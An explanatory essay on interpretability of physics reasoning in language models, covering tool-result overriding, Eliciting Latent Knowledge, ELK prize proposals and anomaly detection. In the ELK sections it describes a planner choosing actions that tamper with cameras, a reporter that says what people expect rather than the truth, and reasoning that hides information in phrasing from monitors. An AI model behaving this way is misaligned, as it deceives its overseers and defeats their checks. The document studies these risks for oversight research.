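Here $s$ is the scene, $E$ is the engine's prediction and $C$ is the learned correction.

Suppose the engine predicts that a ball dropped from 1 metre rebounds to 64 centimetres. A tennis ball rebounds to about 55 centimetres, so the correction is −9. A ball of wet clay doesn't rebound at all, so the correction is −64, and the network supplies everything the system gets right about the bounce. The formula would let the network override the engine like this in every scene. If $C$ learned to output $G(s) - E(s)$, where $G$ is the network's own physics, the engine's prediction would cancel out and the system would always return $G(s)$. Someone who read only the scene file and the trajectory would then be reading a simulation that had no effect on the answer.

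To address this, engineers can apply the correction before the engine runs, by letting the network adjust the contact settings in the scene file. This works for the tennis ball, and the correction is then a number that anyone can read. It fails for the clay, because no setting lets a rigid ball flatten. Engineers can also limit the size of the correction. With a limit of 10 centimetres, the system could handle the tennis ball and report the clay as a case that the engine doesn't cover. Either way, they can record every correction, so they at least know how far the system departs from the engine.

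### When the model goes against the engine

Step 3 concerns whether a model's own physics still affects its answer after it receives the engine's result. Several groups have measured how often models disregard a tool's output.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which two pieces of wood collide and the hint is that X moves faster afterwards. When asked which one moves faster, the model answered Y. They report that such errors were much rarer in larger models.

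They also gave GPT-3 false hints. Its few-shot score fell from 84.2 percent to 39.6 percent, roughly what it scores without an engine. This looks like a model that depends on the engine, but a model that depended on it completely should have done much worse. Suppose GPT-3 follows the hint on a fixed share $f$ of the questions and otherwise answers as it would without one. Its score with true hints gives

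$$f + (1-f)\times 0.382 = 0.842,$$

so $f$ is about 0.74. If following a false hint always leads to a wrong answer, the score with false hints should be $0.26 \times 0.382$, or about 10 percent. It was four times that. Perhaps GPT-3 rejected false hints more often than true ones, which would require some physics of its own. Or perhaps many of the altered hints didn't rule out the right answer. The average scores can't separate the two explanations.

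Xu and colleagues found clearer cases in mathematics. In one problem, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The code returned 17, which is correct, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18. They used a language model to check more than 32,000 solutions for such conflicts. Between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong solutions contained a contradiction between the model's reasoning and the tool's result, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For each of four models on each of four sets of problems, the model ignored a correct tool result in at least 15 percent of its errors.

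These are shares of the errors, so they don't mean that the models ignored 15 percent of all results. But they do show that a model's own calculation can override a tool. The conflicts were visible because the models write out their reasoning. A model that answered without writing out its reasoning could override the tool without leaving a trace in the text.

With factual questions, small models tend towards the opposite fault. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, first asked models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 542 questions without tools. They then asked again with a tool result that they had made either correct or incorrect. Across four instruction-trained models:

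- When the model had been wrong and the tool was right, it followed the tool in 86.0 to 93.1 percent of cases.
- When the model had been right and the tool was wrong, it kept its own answer in only 6.5 to 17.1 percent.
- When both were wrong, it repeated the tool's answer in 78.4 to 86.0 percent.

The mathematics models may have behaved differently because of how they were tested. They had pages of their own reasoning in view when the tool's result arrived, while Varlamov and colleagues asked for the unaided answer in a separate session. If that explains the difference, a model that first works out the baseballs' fall in writing would be more likely to give an answer that contradicts the engine's result than one that calls the engine immediately.

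Whether a model counts as disregarding a tool also depends on the test. *ToolFailBench* (2026) counts a result as ignored when the final answer omits the value that the tool returned. This misses a model that ignores the tool but works out the same value itself. Corrupting the result is a better test for step 3, because a model that uses the tool should then give a corrupted answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) does this for arithmetic and records how often the final answer matches the corrupted number. Interventions on hidden states use the same idea, but here the researcher changes a line of text whose meaning is already known.

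### A correct simulation and a wrong answer

A model can also misuse a simulator's result without having learned any physics that conflicts with it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave language models 158 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry, along with PHREEQC, a program that simulates it. PHREEQC writes a long report, and a model can also have it write chosen quantities to a second file, which shows the same values with more digits.

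In one question, GPT-5.1 had to find the pH of water after a little sulphuric acid was added. The report gives the correct answer, 2.751, but GPT-5.1 never opened it. It read 2.75065 from its own file, cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750, one of the wrong options.

When the researchers saved the report as a file instead of pasting it into the prompt, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42 to 60 percent of runs, compared with about 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the stages of GPT-5.2's work. Its first three rows cover the 137 questions with numerical answers.

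| GPT-5.2 | Report in the prompt | Report saved as a file | Saved, with an instruction to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of its simulations printed the correct value | 65.0% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| It saw the value, if a simulation had printed it | 96.6% | 90.7% | 95.4% |
| It gave the correct answer, if it had seen the value | 95.3% | 82.4% | 98.8% |
| Correct answers to all 158 questions | 67.7% | 58.0% | 66.8% |

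Once the instructions named the report as the source to trust, GPT-5.2 almost always answered correctly when it had seen the right value. Telling it to round correctly didn't help. For this model and this kind of question, step 3 mostly holds. The questions were hard to answer without the simulator (no model scored above 46.2 percent), and the wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit, so the models had little knowledge of their own to rely on instead of the result.

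### Scenes that don't match the question

The first row of that table is relevant to step 4. In 35 percent of runs, none of GPT-5.2's simulations printed the correct value, even with the report in the prompt. In only about 5 percent did it have the correct value and then miss or misuse it. Most of these failures therefore came from the input files. In the baseball example, this would be like a model describing the scene wrongly and then reading the outcome correctly.

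Calling an external simulator partly helps interpretability, because it leaves input files that people can read, while an end-to-end model leaves no such record. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt every input that the models had written and reran all 11,007 simulations. They compared about 5,000 of the new reports with the originals, and all matched apart from the order of some lines. They could then work out where each run had gone wrong without a person or another model judging it.

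However, a wrong file doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the scene. Zhang and colleagues also gave 75 of the questions to someone with eight years of PHREEQC experience. This expert answered 60 correctly and declined to answer 13 because the simulation matched none of the options. Descriptions in words leave out details, such as the air in the baseball question, and even an expert may fill the gaps differently from the person who wrote the question.

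Step 4 has a more basic problem in *Mind's Eye* itself. One model writes the scene file, and another, GPT-3, answers the question from only the question text and a one-sentence hint. So the file can't show how GPT-3 represents the scene. GPT-3 may have no representation of the two baseballs beyond the words, or one that contradicts the file. Newer agents usually use the same model to write the file and read the result, which makes the file better evidence, though it still shows only what the model wrote for the engine.

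*ByteSized32* (2023) proposes examining what a language model knows by having it write simulators. The model writes a small text game about an everyday task, and the researchers check, among other things, how accurately the game represents the physical world. If the game lets water boil in a cold pan, they have found a mistake in a specific line. A correct line is weaker evidence of what the model knows, because the model may have copied it from similar programs without being able to use the same rule in its own answers.

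The scene file is therefore a reliable record of what the engine simulated, but a less reliable record of what the model represents. Knowing what the engine simulated may be enough in many cases to address the honesty worry from 2022. If a system reports that a ball will be at a certain place after two seconds, a person can rerun the file and check whether the report matches the simulation. They can often check separately whether the file matches the real scene by looking at the scene.

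### Comprehensive AI Services

The discussion of *Mind's Eye* was part of a wider debate about how to design AI systems. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that general capability could come from many specialised services, each with a limited task and limited resources, instead of from one agent that pursues its own goals across every domain. People might then get most of the benefits of a very capable system with less risk.

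One reader saw *Mind's Eye* as a step in this direction because the language model and the physics engine are separate services. Another thought that improving a language model's grasp of physics looked more like a step towards a general agent. The combination could serve either purpose, because a later model could train on the pipeline's output and then work without the engine.

Suppose a neural network replaced MuJoCo and communicated with the language model in a format the two had learned themselves. On a reasonable reading of Drexler's idea, the system would still be a collection of services, because its parts would still be separate. But an inspector could no longer read the engine, the scene description or the result. *Mind's Eye* has its interpretability benefits because people designed the engine and its file format, and dividing a system into parts wouldn't provide them by itself.

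A common objection to Drexler's model is that services that work together closely enough behave like a single agent. Suppose a robot has to knock a ball into a bin. Its language model writes a thousand scene files, each with a slightly different push, runs them all in MuJoCo and picks one push for the robot to carry out. Every file is readable and MuJoCo has no goals, but the whole system plans ahead and acts on its plan. The rule for choosing the push is in the language model, not in any of the files.

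Still, the files can show whether the robot simulated a safer option before it acted. If its push also breaks a vase, an engineer can search the record for a simulated push that would have put the ball in the bin without breaking the vase. If she finds one, she still has to find out why the language model didn't choose it.

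## Finding and reading a simulator inside an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model produces no scene file to check its reports against, so people would have to read its physics from its hidden states. They could train a second network to read those states and answer questions about them in plain language. But that network might learn to give the answers people expect, even when the hidden states represent something different.

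### Two reporters that agree in training

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a network that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses this predictor to look for actions that lead to good-looking videos. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera, so that the video looks good whatever happens in the room. The predictor may well represent the tampering, because tampering affects the video. To try to extract that information, people can train a reporter, a network that answers questions using the predictor's hidden state, but they can train it only on questions they can answer themselves.

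The same set-up fits the question from 2022, whether a system is honest when it reports that object X will be at position Y at time T. Suppose a robot drops a ball from 20 metres. The predictor receives the moment of release and the first second of video. It predicts the rest of the video and the moment when a switch on the floor clicks as the ball lands. Someone asks where the ball will be 1.5 seconds after release, and the correct answer is 9.0 metres up. Two very different reporters could give it:

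- A direct translator finds the ball's height in the predictor's hidden state and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person who watched the predicted video would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

Now a fault delays the camera's video by half a second. The predictor can detect the delay because the ball on the screen starts to move half a second after its release. It therefore predicts delayed video, which at 1.5 seconds shows the ball where it was at 1.0 seconds.

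| Camera | Height on screen at 1.5 s | Height in the predictor's state | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 9.0 m | 9.0 m | 9.0 m | 9.0 m |
| Half a second late | 15.1 m | 9.0 m | 9.0 m | 15.1 m |

Tracking the real ball as well as the one on the screen would help the predictor, because the switch clicks after 2.02 seconds, when the delayed video still shows the ball 8.7 metres up.

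The translator's report is honest in the sense that mattered in the 2022 discussion, because it matches the predictor's simulation. It would still be honest if the predictor had gravity slightly wrong and put the ball at 8.5 metres. The human simulator's answer correctly predicts what people will believe, but it isn't reliable information about the ball.

More training examples of the same kind wouldn't separate the translator from the human simulator. If people don't notice that the camera is late, they label the example "15.1 metres", which rewards the human simulator and penalises the translator. If they do notice, the human simulator can predict that they will and give the corrected answer. Better sensors help in this example, since anyone who listens for the switch will find the fault. But the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that for some kinds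 of tampering, no possible sensor would reveal what had happened.

Whether training produces a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge or one that imitates a person may depend on which is simpler. Translation takes almost no computation if the predictor stores the height in metres, but it could take more than imitation does if the predictor represents the scene in terms very unlike ours. This is why Christiano and colleagues treat ontology identification as a crucial part of the problem. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

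They reached this view by argument, not experiment. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" tries to construct a case in which it would work poorly. A successful breaker shows that the strategy could fail, but not how often it would.

### Proposals for ruling out the human simulator

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to obtain the translator, and it awarded 32 prizes from 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of the proposals into families and gives the counterexamples the Center had found. Three of these families are directly relevant to physics.

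One proposal is to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of a camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. Events in the room are almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, but on the tenth the human simulator switches to reporting that nothing is missing. But honest answers can jump too, because a tiny change in a ball's momentum can decide whether it hits a post, and so where it is a few seconds later. The penalty wouldn't help at all with the late camera, because the human simulator's answer rises smoothly from 9.0 to 15.1 metres as the delay grows.

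Another family of proposals would penalise a reporter for using many of the predictor's activations (the numbers in its hidden states). This could favour the translator, which needs only a height, over the human simulator if the simulator has to look at a whole video. But the predictor might compute the late height as a single number before it draws the video, and the human simulator could then read that number and use just as few activations as the translator. The Center's general counterexample is that working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true.

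The third uses the reporter to design an intervention. Researchers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later computation, and see how the other answers change. Suppose they change the ball's height at 1.0 seconds from 15.1 metres to 10 and leave its speed unchanged. The translator's answer for 1.5 seconds should then be 3.9 metres, by the law of falling bodies. This is close to the condition on the transition rule given earlier, with the reporter as the decoder.

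A test of physical consistency would catch a reporter whose answers were unrelated to one another. It might not catch the human simulator, which describes the ball at an earlier moment, because a delayed video of a falling ball still obeys the law of gravity. At 1.0 seconds, the ball on the screen is 18.8 metres up and moving at 4.9 metres per second. If researchers change the represented ball so that the screen shows it at 10 metres with that speed, the human simulator's answer for 1.5 seconds becomes 6.3 metres, which is correct for a ball moving that slowly.

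### What reading would require

Reading a learned simulator well enough to settle such cases takes four things:

1. Location: researchers can say which hidden states hold the simulated state and which layers apply the transition rule.
2. Translation: the simulator's quantities map onto ones that people use.
3. Discovery: researchers can find the map without guessing those quantities first.
4. Reach: the map still holds in conditions unlike the ones in which they found it.

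The video encoders that Joseph and colleagues studied partly meet the requirement of location. Direction of motion becomes readable at a layer about a third of the way through, but it takes up dozens of dimensions there, so it can't be traced to a single place within the layer. None of the orbit or video studies identifies the layers that carry out the transition rule, which turns one physical state into the next.

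The Center describes a worse hypothetical case, in which a predictor keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language, and the place of each fact depends on the order in which the predictor happened to detect things. Someone reading the network couldn't know in advance where to look for the ball's height. No orbit or video experiment has found such a network.

The orbit networks contain both the force and the shape of the ellipse in readable form, so at least some of their internal representations can be translated into human quantities. Most known failures involve quantities that no probe found, such as an object's stiffness in networks that didn't have to predict touch, and the networks may never have computed them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* raises a different concern, that a network could have the information in a form with no simple human counterpart. Probes are poorly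 suited to settle this because they only look for quantities that people already have.

Developers can also train the network to be more readable, as Tan and colleagues did when they added prediction targets in which each hidden quantity appears in a simple way. For drag, they used an object gliding freely, whose speed $v$ satisfies

$$\log|v_{t+4}| - \log|v_t| = -4\gamma\,\Delta t.$$

With a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.05 seconds, the target is −0.2 for a drag $\gamma$ of 1 and −0.4 for a drag of 2. To predict this number, a network has to represent the drag almost directly. That made drag much easier to read from the network, though the network still misused it when forecasting.

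Probes have missed what a network represents because researchers didn't know what to look for. Linear probes of Othello-GPT did badly until researchers looked for the current player's and the opponent's discs instead of black and white ones. The networks trained on damped springs may use a method the researchers didn't test for. Liu and colleagues name this reliance on knowing what to look for as a limitation of their study of orbits, and suggest that a second network or an automatic search for formulas could examine the hidden states instead.

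The fine-tuning test that Vafa and colleagues used avoids part of the problem because it requires knowing only which inputs lead to similar states. Its result therefore doesn't depend on whether a network stores a ball's height or its energy. But someone still has to propose what the state is, and the test scores the whole network without showing what state it represents for any particular ball.

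Researchers at the Center have suggested finding a quantity through the patterns it explains. Their example was gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, but the same method applies to a rolling ball. Suppose a network predicts the clicks of two light gates on a track, and each gate clicks in 0.1 percent of time steps. If the clicks were independent, gate B would click a fixed interval after gate A in 0.0001 percent of time steps. The actual rate is 0.01 percent, a hundred times higher, because balls roll from one gate to the other. The part of the network that accounts for this excess probably represents the ball. In principle, a search could find that part without anyone specifying "ball" or "velocity".

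Reach is the least tested of the four. The results from Tan's recordings of a real robot are somewhat encouraging, since a probe trained to predict force from the network could do so even on tasks left out of the training data entirely. By contrast, researchers have tested the orbit probes only with a sun of one fixed mass. The human simulator would also be a failure of reach, because it is a map that works only as long as the camera does. Researchers did not train a reporter and then break the camera in any of these experiments, so this failure remains an untested concern in physics.

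### Force laws from graph networks

Some methods, such as symbolic regression, return an equation instead of a probe score. Symbolic regression produced five incompatible formulas for the orbit transformer, and it is practical only when the formula has a few inputs. In a two-dimensional world with ten bodies, the acceleration of one body depends on 20 coordinates and 10 masses, and searching over formulas with 30 inputs is usually infeasible.

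Miles Cranmer and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering symbolic models from deep learning with inductive biases*, got around this with a type of network that splits the problem into pairs. In a graph network, a small network $\phi$ takes two bodies and returns a short vector called a message. Another small network $\psi$ turns the sum of the messages into an acceleration. Leaving out the receiving body's own properties, this gives

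$$a_i = \psi\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}\phi(x_i, x_j)\Big).$$

Training also penalised large messages, which pushes entries that the network doesn't need towards zero. In a flat world, ideally only two remain.

The structure nearly forces those two entries to contain the force. Suppose one neighbour sends message $\phi_1$ and by itself causes acceleration $a_1$, and another sends $\phi_2$ and causes $a_2$. Forces add up, so both together must cause $a_1 + a_2$. Hence

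$$\psi(\phi_1+\phi_2) = \psi(\phi_1)+\psi(\phi_2).$$

A continuous function with this property is multiplication by a matrix. So if the network predicts accelerations correctly for any set of neighbours, its two-entry messages must be the true forces, perhaps rotated and stretched. Symbolic regression on one entry might then return $(0.8\,\Delta x - 0.3\,\Delta y)\,m/r^3$, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ give the neighbour's relative position. The coefficients 0.8 and −0.3 come from the rotation and stretching, and the rest is an inverse-square law.

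Cranmer and colleagues recovered several known force laws in this way. They also found that an extracted formula can predict unfamiliar data better than the network it came from. The formula and the network are therefore different functions, and a person who reads the formula sees a cleaned-up version of what the network computes.

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos et al., 2023) applied the approach to 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. The search returned Newton's law of gravitation, and training produced good estimates of the bodies' masses, which the researchers hadn't supplied. But they had built into the network Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), his third law (forces between two bodies are equal and opposite), and the assumption that all places and directions are alike. The search only had to find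 how the force depends on mass and distance.

Of the four requirements, the design settled location before training began, because the network could represent the force only in its messages. It also settled much of the translation. The network isn't fully end-to-end by the definition used here, because people wrote part of its physics by hand.

Liu and colleagues also say that this line of work generally relies on strong assumptions such as sparsity, symmetry or a graph. Their own approach assumes much less. They gave a transformer continuous coordinates, noisy training and a short memory, which were enough to make the force readable. They didn't extract a formula. If a researcher tries to do so by training a probe on Newton's forces and running symbolic regression on its output, the search will return Newton's law because the researcher put it into the probe. A fair search has to use the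 hidden states themselves, where hundreds of entries might each hold a mixture of many quantities.

Vafa and colleagues avoided that problem by running the search on their network's own force predictions, but their transformer had none of the structure that Lemos and colleagues built into theirs. Vafa and colleagues regard such structure as a promising way to improve these models. But for interpretability, a network that people design around known physics is least useful where they don't know the physics.

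### Programs from recurrent networks

Other researchers have recovered whole programs from trained networks. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks and tried to convert each network into Python code automatically, succeeding on 32 of the tasks.

Adding two binary numbers from right to left is an easy example. All the network needs to remember between columns is whether to carry a 1. After training, its hidden states may therefore gather in two clusters. The method labels the clusters 0 and 1, then records which output and which next cluster follow from each combination of cluster and input digits. That takes a table of eight rows. A search for a short rule that reproduces the table can then return something like this, where `c` is the carry:

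```
s = a + b + c
output = s % 2
c = s // 2
```

The approach depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the network is recurrent, so it applies the same weights at every step and there is only one rule to find, in a known place. The second is that the hidden states fall into separate groups that can represent whole numbers or bits.

A simulator of a falling ball violates the second assumption, because heights and velocities vary continuously and a table of them would need billions of rows. Researchers would have to search for a formula instead, and would run into the difficulties of symbolic regression again. A conventional transformer violates the first assumption too, since each layer has its own weights.

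### Reading what the model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another way to read a simulator inside them. If a model writes that a ball is at 15.1 metres and falling at 9.8 metres per second, it has already translated its state into metres and seconds, so researchers don't have to locate a hidden state or guess which quantities to look for.

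This works only if the model computes its answer from the numbers it writes. Anyone who can edit the text can test that. Suppose a researcher changes the written speed from 9.8 to 5 metres per second, lets the model continue, and checks the ball's height half a second later. A model that uses its own text should now put the ball at 11.4 metres. If it still gives 9.0, the answer came from somewhere else, perhaps the original question or a remembered formula.

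A model's account of its own method can also be wrong even when its answer is right. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. A model that explains a falling ball with $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ might likewise have computed the height another way.

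Written reasoning should be most informative about problems that a model can't solve in a single forward pass. A network can work out free fall without writing anything, but a conventional transformer that correctly simulates a box of tumbling gravel has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back.

The intermediate results don't have to be in plain words, though. The *ELK prize results* discusses a reporter that passes information to another AI through its phrasing and syntax, without changing what a person would take the text to mean. A model's reasoning could in principle encode a ball's position in the same way. With ordinary training, it seems more likely that the text would just become shorter and more idiosyncratic, because nothing in training rewards clarity.

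How much people can learn from the text may also change from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning roughly that an observer could tell less from the model's reasoning about what it was doing. A lab that relies on written reasoning to check a model's physics would therefore need to repeat, for every new model, tests like the one with the altered speed.

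### Complete and partial reading

The participant who raised the honesty worry in 2022 thought that people could extract the physics simulator from an end-to-end model if they had completely solved interpretability. By then, the participant added, they would be most of the way to solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If that is right, extraction can't help in the meantime, and calling a physics engine is the only practical way to get readable physics.

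This is too strong as a general claim. Cranmer and colleagues extracted force laws from a network in 2020, when researchers could explain very little of what goes on in large networks. But they had chosen a network whose structure made extraction easy. The claim may well be close to true for a large language model without such structure, and the failed attempt on the orbit transformer is consistent with that.

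Many checks, however, need much less than the whole simulator. To verify the report that the ball will be 9.0 metres up, a person needs one number from the hidden states and good reason to trust the reading. They don't need to know the rule for collisions or how the network handles friction. To find out whether a model predicts that heavier balls fall faster, a researcher can change the represented mass and see whether the predicted landing time changes. She needs a map for the mass, but she can do this without knowing how the network computes landing times.

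The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a check that needs even less translation. Researchers take inputs where they are sure nobody has tampered with the sensors and find the normal reason for a pattern in the predictions. They then test whether the same reason applies on a new input. When the camera works, the video shows the ball at 9.0 metres because the represented ball is at 9.0 metres at that moment, whereas the height shown by the late camera comes from the ball's earlier position. A detector could flag that change even if nobody had thought of delays and the "reason" was a large mathematical object that no person could follow.

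The Center wants this because a planning program might choose actions that corrupt the measurements instead of achieving the real goal. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that if corrupting the measurements is easier, a powerful system may take creative actions to do so. People would then need to tell whether a video looks good because the system achieved the goal or because it corrupted the measurements.

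A flag shows only that something is different. It doesn't give the ball's true height, and it may have a harmless cause, such as a new camera angle or the first time a ball bounces off a wall. People most want to check a simulator on unfamiliar scenes, so a detector that flagged every one of them would be of little use.

The experiments so far use language models instead of physics predictors. Mallen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to give systematically wrong answers when a certain name appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually still recover the right answer from the middle layers, even on questions harder than those in their training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tried to flag the abnormal cases in similar models without knowing what was wrong with them. The detectors separated normal from abnormal cases well on some tasks, but no detector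 did so on every task.

These results suggest that researchers could partly read a simulator inside an end-to-end model, but the evidence is limited. The models had learned the right answers before the researchers added the errors, so they probably still represented those answers in a familiar form. A predictor that learned its physics from video alone might represent the ball in a form that is much harder to read.

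Partial reading has the most trouble showing that something is absent. If a researcher finds the ball's height in a network and shows that changing it changes the answer, the network could still contain another copy of the height, or a rule of thumb that takes over in certain scenes. To rule these out, it seems she would need to account for everything that feeds into the answer, which is close to what the 2022 participant meant by a complete solution.

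For particular scenes, the researcher can use an easier test and replace the network's hidden states, as in the spring study. If the network still predicts 9.0 metres when its hidden states contain only the ball's height and velocity, it doesn't need a second source of physics for that scene. She would have to repeat the test for the short tower, the table and the late camera, and each result would cover only scenes like the ones she tried.
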